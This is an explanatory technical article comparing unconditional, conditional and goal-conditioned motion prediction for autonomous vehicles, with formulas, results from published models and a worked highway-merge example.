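# Unconditional, conditional and goal-conditioned motion prediction for autonomous vehicles: what each assumes about the ego vehicle's future

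## What are the three prediction tasks, and how do they differ?

Motion prediction is the part of an autonomous vehicle's software that forecasts where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. It comes between perception, which turns data from cameras and laser scanners into a list of tracked objects, and planning, which picks the path and speed the autonomous vehicle will follow. The autonomous vehicle itself is called the ego vehicle. The others are called road users, or "agents" in much of the literature, which usually counts the ego vehicle as an agent too.

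Splitting the work this way makes sense if each stage can finish without knowing what the next one will decide. As Ngiam, Caine and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scene Transformer*, prediction and planning do not meet that condition, because the ego vehicle's actions may change what other road users do, and their actions may change which plan is good. For example, edging into a gap can make the driver behind brake, while hanging back will not. The right forecast for that driver therefore depends on a decision the ego vehicle has not yet made.

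The planner chooses the ego vehicle's future, so a predictor that runs before it treats that future as unknown, like any other road user's. *PRECOG* (Rhinehart, McAllister and colleagues, 2019) builds its forecasting model around this difference. Its robot car has a goal and can choose its own actions, but what the human drivers around it will do is uncertain, and the car can influence them only through those actions. According to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025), a predictor also usually returns several possible futures for many road users, whereas a learned planner tends to return a single trajectory for one vehicle.

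The three prediction tasks differ in how they handle the ego vehicle's future, which is still undecided when the prediction is made. Unconditional prediction leaves it out and forecasts from the past alone. Conditional prediction is given a complete future trajectory for the ego vehicle. Goal-conditioned prediction is given only a position the ego vehicle is to reach.

### Logs, horizons and joint forecasts

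Developers train predictors on logs, or recordings of real traffic. A widely used collection is the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*. It holds more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from six US cities, with the position, heading, size and velocity of every tracked object ten times a second, plus maps and traffic-light states. Models train on 9.1-second windows cut from these scenes. Each window contains ten past samples, the present one, and 80 future samples that serve as the correct answer. The answer includes the ego vehicle's future, which is already decided because the log records how a human or an earlier driving system steered it.

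The horizon is how far ahead a prediction reaches. It is 8 seconds in the Waymo data and 3 to 6 seconds in the older datasets that Ettinger and colleagues compare it with. Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) predicted 15 seconds ahead in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, using Waymo's in-house recordings. A longer horizon gives road users more time to react to one another, so how a task treats the ego vehicle's future matters more.

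Forecasts also differ in whether they are marginal, with a separate probability distribution for each road user's future, or joint, with one distribution over all their futures together. For example, two cars may be approaching a gap wide enough for only one, with each equally likely to go first. Marginal forecasts would give each car a one-half probability of going, without ruling out that both go. A joint forecast can assign all its probability to the two outcomes in which one car goes and the other yields. Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023), in *MotionLM*, call marginal predictions insufficient as input to a planner because they leave out the dependence between road users' actions.

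Marginal and joint say nothing yet about the ego vehicle. Either kind of forecast can come with or without information about its plan.

### How researchers score a forecast

Since the future is uncertain, most models return several guesses, commonly six, each with a probability. The standard error measures then look for the best one:

- **minADE** (minimum average displacement error) is the distance in metres between predicted and recorded position, averaged over the whole horizon, for whichever guess comes closest.
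- **minFDE** (minimum final displacement error) is the same kind of distance at the last time step only.
- **Miss rate** is the share of cases in which none of the guesses falls within a set tolerance of the recording.

The tolerance varies: the Argoverse dataset uses 2 metres at the end point, while Ettinger and colleagues allow 3 metres sideways and 6 metres lengthwise at 8 seconds, because they consider a wrong lane a worse error than a wrong speed. They shrink both limits by up to half for slow-moving objects. For joint predictions, each guess covers all the road users in the scene together. They take the minimum over these combined guesses, and count a guess as a miss if any road user is outside the tolerance.

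Both distance measures count only a model's best guess, so five absurd guesses don't worsen the score if the sixth is right. Ettinger and colleagues show that minADE improves artificially as a model is allowed more guesses. The measures also compare every guess with the one future that happened, so a low minADE on a log is not direct evidence of what other drivers would have done had the ego vehicle behaved differently.

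Ngiam and colleagues trained two versions of their model, which differ only in the order of two operations in the training loss. The marginal version picks the best of six guesses for each road user separately and then adds up the errors. The joint version adds up the errors of all road users within each of the six futures and then picks the best future. On Waymo scenes with two interacting road users, where the joint measure applies, the joint version had a scene-level minADE of 1.72 metres for vehicles, against 2.04 for the marginal version. On the standard scenes, where each vehicle was scored separately, the joint version did worse, at 1.53 metres against 1.17. This is roughly as expected, since a joint guess has to be right about all road users at once. A leaderboard of marginal scores can therefore rank the less useful model first.

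All of this is open-loop evaluation, which compares the model's output with the recording and never acts on it. In closed-loop evaluation, the planner drives inside a simulator, and its decisions affect what happens next. On the nuPlan benchmark, for instance, a planner steers for 15 seconds at ten updates a second and earns a score based on its progress, its at-fault collisions and whether it stays on the drivable area. The surrounding traffic may replay the log, in which case a car will drive into an ego vehicle that stops where the recorded one did not. In reactive simulation, the other vehicles respond to the ego vehicle. The choice of traffic can change a planner's score considerably. *MDG* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists results on the same benchmark in which the planner PLUTO scores 88.89 against replayed traffic and 78.11 against reactive traffic, while the planner PDM-Closed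 stays near 92 in both. Wang and colleagues warn that a better open-loop predictor does not necessarily make a better driving system.

### The three tasks in one notation

Let C be the scene at the moment of prediction, consisting of the map, the traffic lights, and the past positions of all road users, including the ego vehicle. Let X be the ego vehicle's future trajectory, a sequence of positions X_1, ..., X_T ending at the prediction horizon, and let Y be the future trajectories of all other road users. Lowercase letters are particular values, so x is one specific ego trajectory. The expression p(Y | C) means the probability of Y given C.

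**Unconditional prediction** estimates p(Y | C). Many models also forecast the ego vehicle, treating it as another road user, and so estimate p(X, Y | C). In both versions, the ego vehicle's entire future is unknown to the model, even if the downstream planner has a firm plan. Tolstaya and colleagues call such models "passive" and note that they must either implicitly account for all possible ego actions or ignore interaction.

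**Conditional prediction** estimates p(Y | X = x, C), taking the ego vehicle's entire future as given. Tolstaya and colleagues phrase the query as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" A planner with twenty candidate trajectories can run the query once for each and compare the predictions. However, the formula describes what others do when the ego vehicle is observed to follow x, which may differ from what they would do if the planner made it follow x. For this reason, Seff and colleagues do not claim that their conditional forecasts capture causal relationships.

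**Goal-conditioned prediction** estimates p(X, Y | X_T = g, C), where g is the goal position. The goal fixes the ego vehicle's final position but not its path, its speed profile, or whether it passes before or after another road user. The model therefore has to predict the ego vehicle's trajectory together with everyone else's, which is why X also appears to the left of the bar. Rhinehart and colleagues, who presented the first generative multi-agent forecaster of this kind, relax the condition so that the final position need only be near the goal. A goal copied from a log can also reveal how an interaction ended, a problem called outcome leakage here.

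With an 8-second horizon and ten positions a second, X consists of 80 positions. The unconditional model receives none of them, the conditional model all 80, and the goal-conditioned model one. Although one position is close to none, how much goal-conditioned prediction differs from unconditional prediction depends on how much that position implies about the other 79. On an empty straight road it implies very little beyond average speed, but at a merge it may imply most of what matters.

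The formulas distinguish the tasks more clearly than the names used in the literature do. Rhinehart and colleagues use "conditional forecasting" for forecasts that depend on a goal, whereas Tolstaya and colleagues use "conditional behavior prediction" for forecasts that depend on a full trajectory. Checking what a model receives as input is safer than relying on the label.

### Three masks on one grid

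Ngiam and colleagues found a compact way to put all three tasks into one model. Picture a grid with a row for every road user, the ego vehicle included, and a column for every time step, past and future. Each cell holds what the log contains about that road user at that moment. A mask marks each cell as shown or hidden. For a hidden cell the software blanks out the recorded features, and the model has to fill in the position and heading. The idea comes from language models that learn by filling in missing words. The tasks differ only in the mask:

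| Part of the grid | Unconditional | Conditional | Goal-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle, past and present | shown | shown | shown |
| Ego vehicle, future steps before the last | hidden | shown | hidden |
| Ego vehicle, last future step | hidden | shown | shown |
| Others, past and present | shown | shown | shown |
| Others, future | hidden | hidden | hidden |

The model alternates between two kinds of layer. One combines information along a row, which lets the model learn smooth motion for one road user. The other combines information down a column, which lets it learn how road users affect one another at a given moment. Information can also flow backwards in time, so if the mask shows the ego vehicle's position at second 7, that position can affect the forecast for another car at second 2.

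According to the paper's description of its inputs, a shown cell holds heading and velocity as well as position, so the "goal" may well include the ego vehicle's speed on arrival. Ngiam and colleagues also guard against another way that information about the future could reach the model. Logs have gaps where an object was out of sight, and a model that can tell from its input when an object will be visible could exploit this in training and then generalize badly. Their software therefore treats missing entries as hidden under every mask.

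The multi-task experiment compared a model trained with each mask a third of the time with one trained only on the unconditional mask. Learning the other two tasks did not meaningfully reduce accuracy on unconditional prediction across 44,000 evaluation segments. On the interactive validation scenes, scene-level minADE for vehicles was 1.72 metres for both models. For pedestrians it was 1.39 metres for the multi-task model and 1.38 for the unconditional-only model, and for cyclists it was 1.94 and 1.96 respectively.

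*Scene Transformer* offers little evidence of how well its model performs conditional and goal-conditioned prediction. The paper has no table of scores for conditional prediction, and the mask for that task revealed the full trajectory of one of two interacting road users, which was not always the ego vehicle. The goal-conditioned results are mainly pictures in which, depending on its goal, the ego vehicle changes lane or stays in its lane, stops to let an oncoming car turn left, or moves aside in a narrow passage, and the forecasts for other road users change accordingly. An appendix plots the ego vehicle's error with and without the goal, but this is the only trajectory whose endpoint the model was given, and there is no corresponding plot for other road users. The paper therefore shows that one network can handle all three tasks, but not that a goal improves the forecasts of other road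 users.

Later models extend this idea. Instead of either showing or hiding each cell, Huang and colleagues give it its own amount of noise, from almost none to almost pure noise, and train the network to restore the original. They also tested goal conditioning, though they gave goals to labelled target agents and not specifically to the ego vehicle. In 1,000 Waymo scenes, with the recorded end positions as goals, their best setting brought 48.9% of the targets to the goal, with a collision rate of 5.42%. Taking the trajectory nearest the goal from the predictions of MTR, a marginal predictor, raised the share to 69.3% but also raised the collision rate to 15.13%. A joint model is needed to fit the rest of the traffic around a trajectory that reaches the goal, which is harder than choosing the trajectory itself.

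*UniMotion* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single network trained for simulation, prediction and planning, but restricts information flow differently for simulation and prediction. Its planning step reverses the conditional task. The network first predicts everyone's future, then generates the ego vehicle's trajectory using the forecasts for the others as input, which amounts to p(X | Y = y, C). The ego vehicle therefore adapts to the others, but their forecasts are not updated in response to its chosen trajectory. Systems with the same architecture can thus make opposite assumptions about who responds to whom.

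### A merge to compute with

The formulas look similar but give different numbers in the following example, which uses invented probabilities. The ego vehicle is joining a main road from a ramp as a human driver approaches on the main road. The ego vehicle can merge ahead of the human or wait and merge behind.

- The human slows early with probability 0.3 and otherwise keeps speed.
- In the log, ego drivers went first 90% of the time if the human had slowed, and 10% of the time if not.
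- If the ego vehicle goes first although the human kept speed, the human brakes in time with probability 0.6. Otherwise the pass is dangerously close.

No other combination counts as dangerous, because the gap is already open if the human has slowed, and there is no conflict if the ego vehicle waits.

In the notation above, whether the ego vehicle goes first or waits is a coarse summary of X, and everything the human does belongs to Y, including the early slowing. The slowing happens after the moment of prediction but before the ego vehicle commits to either, so it is not part of C and the predictor has to forecast it. The logged ego drivers, however, could watch the human for that second or two and act on what they saw.

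## What does unconditional prediction assume about the ego vehicle?

An unconditional predictor has no input for what the ego vehicle will do next, which might suggest that it assumes nothing about it. In fact it assumes that the ego vehicle will drive the way ego vehicles drove in the logs. In the notation above, the rules of probability give

p(Y | C) = Σ_x p(x | C) · p(Y | X = x, C)

where the sum runs over every trajectory x that the ego vehicle might follow. The factor p(Y | X = x, C) is how often the others did Y, in scenes like C, when the ego vehicle followed x. The factor p(x | C) is how often the logged driver followed x in such scenes. A model trained to predict Y from C never computes either factor, but it fits their weighted average, because that is what the logs contain.

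The planner then chooses its own x, so the logged weights no longer describe the ego vehicle, but the forecast stays the same. This does no harm if other road users would behave the same way whatever the ego vehicle did. Otherwise, the forecast describes traffic around a driver who sometimes goes and sometimes waits, in the logged proportions, while the planner needs a forecast for each choice. If the planner imitates the logged driver, the forecast is right on average over many scenes, but the planner still compares going and waiting against identical traffic.

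### The merge, computed

The probabilities given for the merge produce five possible outcomes:

| Human driver | Ego vehicle | Result | Share of logged merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| slows early | goes first | safe | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.270 |
| slows early | waits | safe | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.030 |
| keeps speed, then brakes in time | goes first | safe | 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.042 |
| keeps speed, does not brake in time | goes first | dangerously close | 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.028 |
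| keeps speed | waits | safe | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.630 |

The human yields in the first three rows, so the unconditional forecast gives yielding a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.342. A planner that holds this forecast fixed assumes a 65.8% chance that the human arrives at full speed, whatever the ego vehicle does. It therefore calculates the same chance of danger if the ego vehicle goes first.

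The true figure in this example is much lower, at 28%. If the ego vehicle went first regardless of what the human did, the human would slow early with probability 0.3. Otherwise, the human would brake in time with probability 0.6, so the probability of failing to yield is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The difference comes from the last row of the table. In 63 of every 100 logged merges, the human kept speed and the ego vehicle waited behind, so the human had no reason to brake. All 63 count as failures to yield in the forecast. The ego vehicle went first and the human failed to brake in time in only 2.8 of every 100 merges.

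A 28% chance of a near miss would still rule out the merge. If the human instead braked in time 99% of the time, going first would be dangerous in only 0.7% of cases, but the planner with the fixed forecast would still calculate a 63.1% risk. More data of the same kind would not help, because the forecast already summarizes the logs accurately.

The forecast also depends on how the logged ego drivers behaved, even if the human stays the same. Suppose the human is the original one, who brakes in time with probability 0.6. If ego drivers had gone first half the time when the human kept speed, instead of a tenth of the time, the forecast of yielding would be 0.51. If they had never gone first in those cases, it would be 0.30. Logs recorded by a cautious planner could therefore make the next planner's forecasts more pessimistic still.

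Pushy logged drivers can cause the opposite error. If they always went first, the predicted probability of yielding would be 0.72, but 0.42 of that would come from other drivers who braked only because a car was already in front of them. A planner that hung back and expected the gap to open by itself would be too optimistic.

### The frozen robot

Wang and colleagues warn that planning on unconditioned forecasts can be biased because it ignores how the ego vehicle's plan affects the scene. In *Two Tasks, One Goal*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) are more specific about the direction of the bias, writing that systems which predict first and plan second rely on the ego vehicle yielding to others, and that this leads to overly conservative driving. The ego vehicle yields because the planner treats the others' paths as fixed, so only the ego vehicle can get out of the way. The forecast itself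 contains no rule that it must yield.

The extreme case is the "freezing robot" problem, which *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described for robots moving through crowds. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours, although a feasible path usually exists. Much of the earlier work attributed this to uncertainty. If a robot forecasts each pedestrian separately, the region where that person might be grows the further ahead it predicts, until the regions cover the floor. Some researchers therefore built better models of individual pedestrians. Others capped the growth of the uncertainty, reasoning that the robot would soon replan with new measurements.

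Trautman and Krause argued that neither the individual forecasts nor their uncertainty had much to do with the problem. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, sets out the reasoning in full. In the notation used here, the planner looks for the robot path x with the lowest expected cost,

J(x) = Σ_y p(y | C) · cost(x, y)

where the cost combines the length of the path with penalties for collisions. The robot's path appears in the cost but not in the forecast p(y | C). Now suppose the forecasts are perfect, so that all the probability falls on a single future y\*. The expected cost becomes cost(x, y\*), and the robot has to find a way between tracks that are already drawn. As more people enter a floor of fixed size, their tracks use up the free space, and the cheapest remaining path becomes more and more expensive. Real forecasts spread each person over a larger area, which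 Trautman argues can only make things worse. Better forecasts of individuals therefore cannot prevent freezing once the crowd is dense enough.

The argument falls short of a proof at two points. First, an extra track never makes the best available path better, but makes that path worse only if it gets in the way. Second, in a single scene, a vague forecast can make a path look better than it is. But averaged over many scenes, a planner given the other road users' fixed tracks can always do at least as well as one without them, so the main conclusion stands.

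The forecast is perfect only for a crowd that ignores the robot. Real pedestrians make room for one another. Trautman shows a group walking side by side that spreads apart as someone approaches from the front. A robot that treats their paths as fixed must go around the whole group, even if they would have let it through. In one run in a university cafeteria, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

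Trautman considers two remedies. The first is to forecast the crowd given the robot's path. He rejects this for crowded settings because he expects the robot to act as if everyone would give way, and he calls such a robot obnoxious and potentially dangerous. The second, which he adopts, is to treat the robot as one more member of the crowd and model everyone's paths jointly, with a term that favours paths that keep their distance from one another. If one person shows no sign of moving aside, new observations gradually outweigh the assumption that people will cooperate, and the robot goes around that person.

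Trautman tested this in the cafeteria over 488 runs, divided among all the methods he compared. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best version of the joint model. He attributes this to extreme evasive manoeuvres, which can themselves be dangerous. At densities approaching one person per square metre, the best version of the joint model performed about as well as a human operating the robot remotely.

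The argument depends on density, and Trautman accepts that fixed forecasts with small uncertainty work well in a sparse crowd. Roads also differ from cafeterias because lanes keep most vehicles out of each other's way, priority rules settle many conflicts in advance, and a car cannot step sideways. The nearest equivalent is a merge into dense traffic where every gap is too short for the ego vehicle. A perfect forecast of how that traffic would move without the ego vehicle contains no usable gap, although one driver could create one by slowing slightly. The cafeteria runs make this mechanism credible for cars, but they can't show how often it matters on the road.

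### What joint forecasts fix

Trautman's joint model connects the pedestrians to one another and to the robot. A predictor can make the first improvement without the second. For example, a joint forecast of all the other vehicles can rule out futures in which two of them occupy the same spot, but still average over whatever the logged ego vehicle did. The merge has only one other driver, so marginal and joint forecasts of the others are identical, and both give 65.8%.

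The first improvement still matters to a planner. In the earlier example of two cars and a gap wide enough for one, treating the marginal forecasts as independent puts a quarter of the probability on both cars going and another quarter on both stopping. The planner then has to plan for two futures that will hardly ever happen.

To compare their marginal model with their joint one, Ngiam and colleagues had to turn separate forecasts into joint ones. The marginal model gave six trajectories for each of two road users, which makes 36 possible pairs. They multiplied the two probabilities in each pair and kept the six pairs with the highest products. On the interactive validation split, the joint model's advantage in scene-level minADE for vehicles grows with the horizon:

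| Horizon | Marginal model, recombined | Joint model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.45 m | 0.41 m | 9% |
| 5 seconds | 0.96 m | 0.84 m | 13% |
| 8 seconds | 2.04 m | 1.72 m | 16% |

This is what one would expect if interactions take time to develop. But part of the gap may come from the recombination rule. Multiplying the probabilities treats the two road users as independent, and the six pairs it keeps may be nearly identical. The joint model's advantage also varied by type of road user. At 8 seconds, its miss rate was lower for vehicles (0.49 against 0.54) but slightly higher for cyclists (0.73 against 0.72).

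Seff and colleagues tested consistency more directly by counting scenes in which the predicted outlines of two road users overlap at any time step. They ran two versions of their model on the interactive validation split. The marginal version predicts each road user's trajectory without information about the other's predicted trajectory, while the joint version passes information between the two predictions twice a second. Joint prediction reduced the overlap rate by 28%, from 0.0404 to 0.0292. In one scene, the marginal forecasts had a turning car and a crossing cyclist collide, while in the joint forecast the car yielded.

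Distance errors barely reflect this. When Seff and colleagues varied how often the two road users exchange information, from once at the start to twice a second, the scene-level minADE fell by 3%, from 0.912 to 0.883 metres. A forecast that sends a car through a cyclist may be only a metre or two from one that doesn't, so the overlap rate is probably a more useful measure for a planner. Even the joint version produced impossible futures in almost 3% of scenes.

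### When the ego vehicle's own forecast becomes the plan

Many joint models forecast the ego vehicle along with everyone else. A system can then skip the separate planner, pick one of the joint futures, and drive the ego vehicle's part of it. Trautman's robot, for example, finds the most probable joint future and follows its own path within it.

GameFormer, as Liu and colleagues describe it, outputs the forecasts and the plan together and models the interaction as a level-k game. In such a game, each player reasons to a limited depth, responding to what the others would do if they reasoned one step less. GameFormer implements this with a stack of layers, each of which revises every road user's future, including the ego vehicle's, in response to the futures that the previous layer produced for everyone.

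The ego vehicle's plan and the forecasts for the other vehicles now fit together, so the ego vehicle no longer does all the yielding, as it does with a fixed forecast. But the plan is sound only if the other vehicles also act as the joint solution predicts. Liu and colleagues say this assumes that one outcome is best for all the vehicles collectively, and they object that such methods treat the other vehicles' behaviour and state as fully known. Each driver decides separately, without access to the ego vehicle's solution, and may have a different outcome in mind.

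In the merge example, the most probable joint future is the last row of the table, at 63%, in which the human keeps speed and the ego vehicle waits. A system that copies the most probable future therefore waits, as the logged drivers usually did. Suppose instead that the system is designed to favour progress and picks the first row, at 27%, in which the human slows early and the ego vehicle goes first. Going first carries no risk in that future, but the system has selected the human's behaviour along with its own, and it controls only its own. If it commits to going first, the human will still slow early only 30% of the time, so the chosen future hides a 28% chance of danger. A fixed forecast overstates the danger in this example.

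A system can reduce this risk by recomputing the joint forecast as it drives and abandoning the maneuver if the human doesn't slow down. Trautman relies on this safeguard, which works better for a slow robot in a cafeteria than for a car near the end of a ramp.

### When the average is good enough

In much of everyday driving, the ego vehicle's plan has little effect on what other road users do. Oncoming traffic behind a barrier doesn't react to a lane change, and the car in front seldom adjusts its speed to suit the car behind. In such cases p(Y | X = x, C) is nearly the same for every plan x under consideration, so the average over plans is close to the prediction for any one of them.

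Some evidence suggests that the loss is small on average, even in scenes selected for interaction. When Seff and colleagues revealed one road user's movements step by step, the minADE for the other fell only from 0.607 to 0.600 metres. But an average over thousands of scenes can hide large errors in a few, and those few may be the merges and unprotected turns where planning depends most on the forecast. The test also used only the movements that road users actually made. In the merge, the ego vehicle would usually have waited, which makes the forecast that the human keeps speed nearly right, and would rarely have pushed in.

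A stronger argument for unconditional prediction is that it takes less computation. A planner can check any number of candidate plans against a single unconditional forecast, whereas conditional prediction needs a new forecast for each plan. Ngiam and colleagues timed their model at 52 milliseconds for a scene with 32 road users and 175 milliseconds for one with 128, without optimizing the software. Running twenty queries one after another would take just over a second in the smaller scene, far too long for a planner that updates ten times a second. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but still takes computing power. Wang and colleagues also note that planning with conditional forecasts takes more and more computation as the number of candidate plans grows.

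Frequent updates also limit the damage from a wrong forecast. If the human starts to brake, the next forecast accounts for it a tenth of a second later. But this helps only after the human has started to react, and if the planner waits for the human to yield before moving, the human may never have a reason to.

A planner can also use an unconditional forecast without treating it as fixed. IJP, a method from Wang and colleagues, needs only one such forecast. It generates several ego trajectories that pass the other vehicles in different ways, such as ahead or behind. For each trajectory, it adjusts the motions of the ego vehicle and its neighbours together, then picks the plan with the lowest overall cost. Because the neighbours can make room, the ego vehicle no longer has to do all the yielding. However, their reactions come from an optimizer and not from recorded behaviour, so the method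 again assumes that other drivers will go along with the outcome the system has computed.

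## How is a predictor conditioned on the ego vehicle's plan, and what does it gain?

A model can also learn those reactions from driving logs, which record how the surrounding traffic moved when a merging driver pushed into a gap or hung back. A planner can then give the model a candidate trajectory for the ego vehicle and get a forecast conditioned on it. Tolstaya and colleagues trained such a model on 19 million scenarios, equivalent to 18 years of continuous driving.

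### From query to forecast

The model takes in two seconds of history, sampled five times a second, and forecasts the next 15 seconds for up to 20 vehicles. Its inputs include the motion of all tracked vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and also turn signals, lane markings and traffic lights. It is conditional because it also takes a query, the complete future trajectory of one vehicle, given as 75 positions.

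From these inputs the network computes 287 possible trajectories for each of the other vehicles, and a probability for each trajectory. A second stage passes information between neighbouring vehicles and recomputes the trajectories once. If Y is the future of a single other vehicle, the forecast is

p(Y = y | X = x, C) = Σ_k π_k(x, C) · Π_t N(y_t; μ_k,t(x, C), S_k,t(x, C))

Here k indexes the 287 trajectories, and π_k is the probability of trajectory k. N is the normal distribution of the position on that trajectory at time step t, with mean μ_k,t and covariance S_k,t. Because π_k, μ_k,t and S_k,t all depend on x, a different query can change which trajectory is most likely, where it runs and how uncertain its positions are. With the query input turned off, the same network gives the unconditional forecast.

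Each of the other vehicles gets its own mixture, so the forecast is conditional on the ego vehicle's plan but marginal for each of the others. It could still send two of them into the same gap. Tolstaya and colleagues discourage this by adding a training penalty for trajectories that bring two vehicles to the same place at the same time.

For each training sample, the software picks one vehicle at random as the query vehicle. It feeds in that vehicle's true future in 95% of samples and leaves the query empty in the other 5%. The network learns to give more probability to whichever of its predicted trajectories is closest to what the other vehicle did, and to move that trajectory closer. Because one network learns both tasks, a difference between its conditional and unconditional forecasts can't come from having trained two separate networks. Because the choice of query vehicle is random,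 most training queries come from vehicles other than the ego vehicle, so a planner that enters its own plan assumes that people respond to an autonomous car as they would to any other.

### What the query adds to accuracy

Tolstaya and colleagues tested the model on more than 8 million pairs of vehicles, using the query vehicle's recorded trajectory as the query. Their main measure, weighted error, is the average distance of the six most likely predicted trajectories from the recording, with each weighted by its probability.

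| Where the query enters the network | Weighted error | minADE |
|---|---|---|
| No query | 3.486 m | 1.207 m |
| Early, with the road and motion data | 3.142 m | 1.170 m |
| Late, at the second stage only | 3.469 m | 1.209 m |
| Both | 3.160 m | 1.172 m |

Early fusion, as the second row is called in the literature, cut the weighted error by 10%. Late fusion alone achieved almost nothing.

The minADE fell by only 3% even with early fusion. Since minADE counts only the best of the six predictions, they probably already included a good one in most cases, and the query helped the model give it more weight. This helps a planner, which has to decide which futures to take seriously. In one scene, the unconditional forecast probably has a car crossing an intersection, while the conditional forecast has it yield to the query vehicle.

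The averages cover every pair in a scene, including cars that don't affect each other, so the gain for pairs that do interact is probably larger. The gain also seems to depend on how far ahead the model predicts. On the public Argoverse data, which reach only 3 seconds ahead, conditioning on the ego vehicle lowered minADE by about 1%, from 0.749 to 0.741 metres.

### Early or late fusion

Late fusion would suit a planner better if it worked, because the network could process the scene once and repeat only its last stage for each candidate plan. It did not help in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) either. The network in that paper forecasts 5 seconds ahead on Waymo's public data. Early fusion reduced its distance errors by roughly 10%, but late fusion made them larger than they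 were with no query.

Schmidt, Huissel and colleagues (2023), in *RESET*, got late fusion to work by having the network choose from a fixed set of 1,000 recorded trajectories instead of computing coordinates. Pedestrians and cyclists have a separate set. Without the ego vehicle's future, the network's most likely prediction was off by an average of 2.26 metres over 6 seconds. Early fusion reduced this error to 2.16 metres and late fusion to 2.17.

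They also tried inserting the plan at other points, and the results suggest that "early" and "late" are too coarse as categories. Feeding the plan into the road map before anything else nearly doubled the error, to 4.37 metres, even though this counts as early fusion.

Late fusion reduces the computation repeated for each plan, but only partly. In Schmidt and colleagues' best early-fusion version, the part of the network that must run again for each new plan holds 83% of the parameters. The late-fusion version reduces this to 64%, and a smaller output stage reduces it to 40%. A planner can also save time by processing all its candidate plans in one batch. Huang and colleagues' early-fusion model took 928 milliseconds to process 10 to 30 plans one at a time and 145 milliseconds to process them in a batch, compared with 68 milliseconds for a single unconditional forecast. Their late-fusion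 model was no faster on the batch, at 149 milliseconds.

Models that generate traffic one time step at a time need no separate query input, because a planner can fix the ego vehicle's motion and let the model generate the other road users' motion around it. Tolstaya and colleagues decided against this because errors can build up from step to step, sampled futures are hard to make diverse enough, and modelling all road users jointly often takes too much computation. More recently, *INTERACT* (2026) uses this approach with SMART, an existing forecaster that needed no retraining to accept ego plans. Other new planners still give the predictor the full ego trajectory, among them *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026).

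### The interactivity score

With both forecasts available from one network, Tolstaya and colleagues could measure how much one vehicle's future reveals about another's. For a particular query x, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(x) = Σ_y p(y | x, C) · log [ p(y | x, C) / p(y | C) ]

It is zero if the query leaves the forecast unchanged. Averaging D(x) over everything the query vehicle might do, weighted by probability, gives the interactivity score:

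I = Σ_x p(x | C) · D(x)

This average is the mutual information between the two futures. (For continuous positions the sums become integrals.)

In the merge example, the human yields in 34.2% of all logged merges. The ego vehicle goes first in 34 of every 100 merges, and the human yields in 92% of those. In the other 66, the ego vehicle waits and the human yields in only 5%. With natural logarithms, D is 0.73 for going first and 0.26 for waiting, so the score is 0.34 × 0.73 + 0.66 × 0.26 = 0.42.

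Doing the calculation the other way round, by asking how much the human's behaviour reveals about the ego vehicle's, also gives 0.42. This is true of any pair, since the score can also be written as

I = Σ_x Σ_y p(x, y | C) · log [ p(x, y | C) / ( p(x | C) · p(y | C) ) ]

and swapping x and y changes nothing. The score therefore cannot tell who influenced whom. In 27 of every 100 merges, the human slowed early and the ego driver took the opening. In about 4, the ego driver pushed in and the human braked. Both kinds of merge raise the score by linking going first with yielding, although a different driver reacted in each.

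When one car closely follows another, the follower reacts to the leader and the leader hardly reacts at all, but the pair has one score. The network's estimate may differ slightly depending on which vehicle supplies the query, because Tolstaya and colleagues approximate the average with only the six most likely query trajectories. That difference is approximation error and doesn't show the direction of influence. A high score also doesn't require either vehicle to have influenced the other. In one of their examples, two cars in parallel lanes slow down together because the traffic light has changed.

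*Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) proposes an alternative that measures influence in one direction, from the ego vehicle to another vehicle. It deletes the ego vehicle from the scene and measures how much the forecast for the other vehicle changes. The result is only the model's estimate of the effect of the ego vehicle's presence, since there is no recording of the same scene without it.

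The symmetric score is still useful for finding scenes worth studying. Few of the 8.9 million pairs that Tolstaya and colleagues scored interact strongly, and the query tended to improve the forecast more for pairs with higher scores. This relationship weakens among the highest-scoring pairs. Many of them are nearly stationary cars close together, so their forecasts have little distance error to remove.

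They also used the score to decide which vehicles matter to the ego vehicle. They kept only a few other vehicles in the scene and measured how much worse the forecast of the ego vehicle became. Choosing vehicles by score worked better than choosing the nearest ones when they kept up to four, but choosing the nearest worked better when they kept more.

### Other ways to ask "what if"

In *PiP*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2020) had already conditioned forecasts on candidate ego trajectories, using the highway datasets NGSIM and HighD. They argued that knowing only the ego vehicle's goal is not enough to predict a merge into congested traffic, because other vehicles' reactions depend on when and how fast the ego vehicle gets there. Their model processes the plan backwards in time so that the near future comes last and has more weight, because they considered the early part of a plan more reliable.

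At 1 second, the plan changed the error by at most one centimetre. At 5 seconds, it reduced the error by 5 to 6%, from 4.27 to 4.04 metres on NGSIM and from 2.81 to 2.63 metres on HighD. The larger effect at 5 seconds fits the idea that reactions take time to show.

For testing, Song and colleagues reduced the ego vehicle's true future to one position per second and fitted a smooth curve through the points. They wanted the input to look more like a planner's current plan, which lacks the many small corrections that shape a recorded trajectory. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction*, present this kind of rough input as a distinguishing feature of their model. They also keep one true position per second, which gives five positions instead of 25.

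Such a trajectory has only five positions, but they are correct, so they still show whether the ego vehicle changed lane, roughly when, and often which car it ended up behind. A rough plan could be wrong about any of these, and neither test covers that case.
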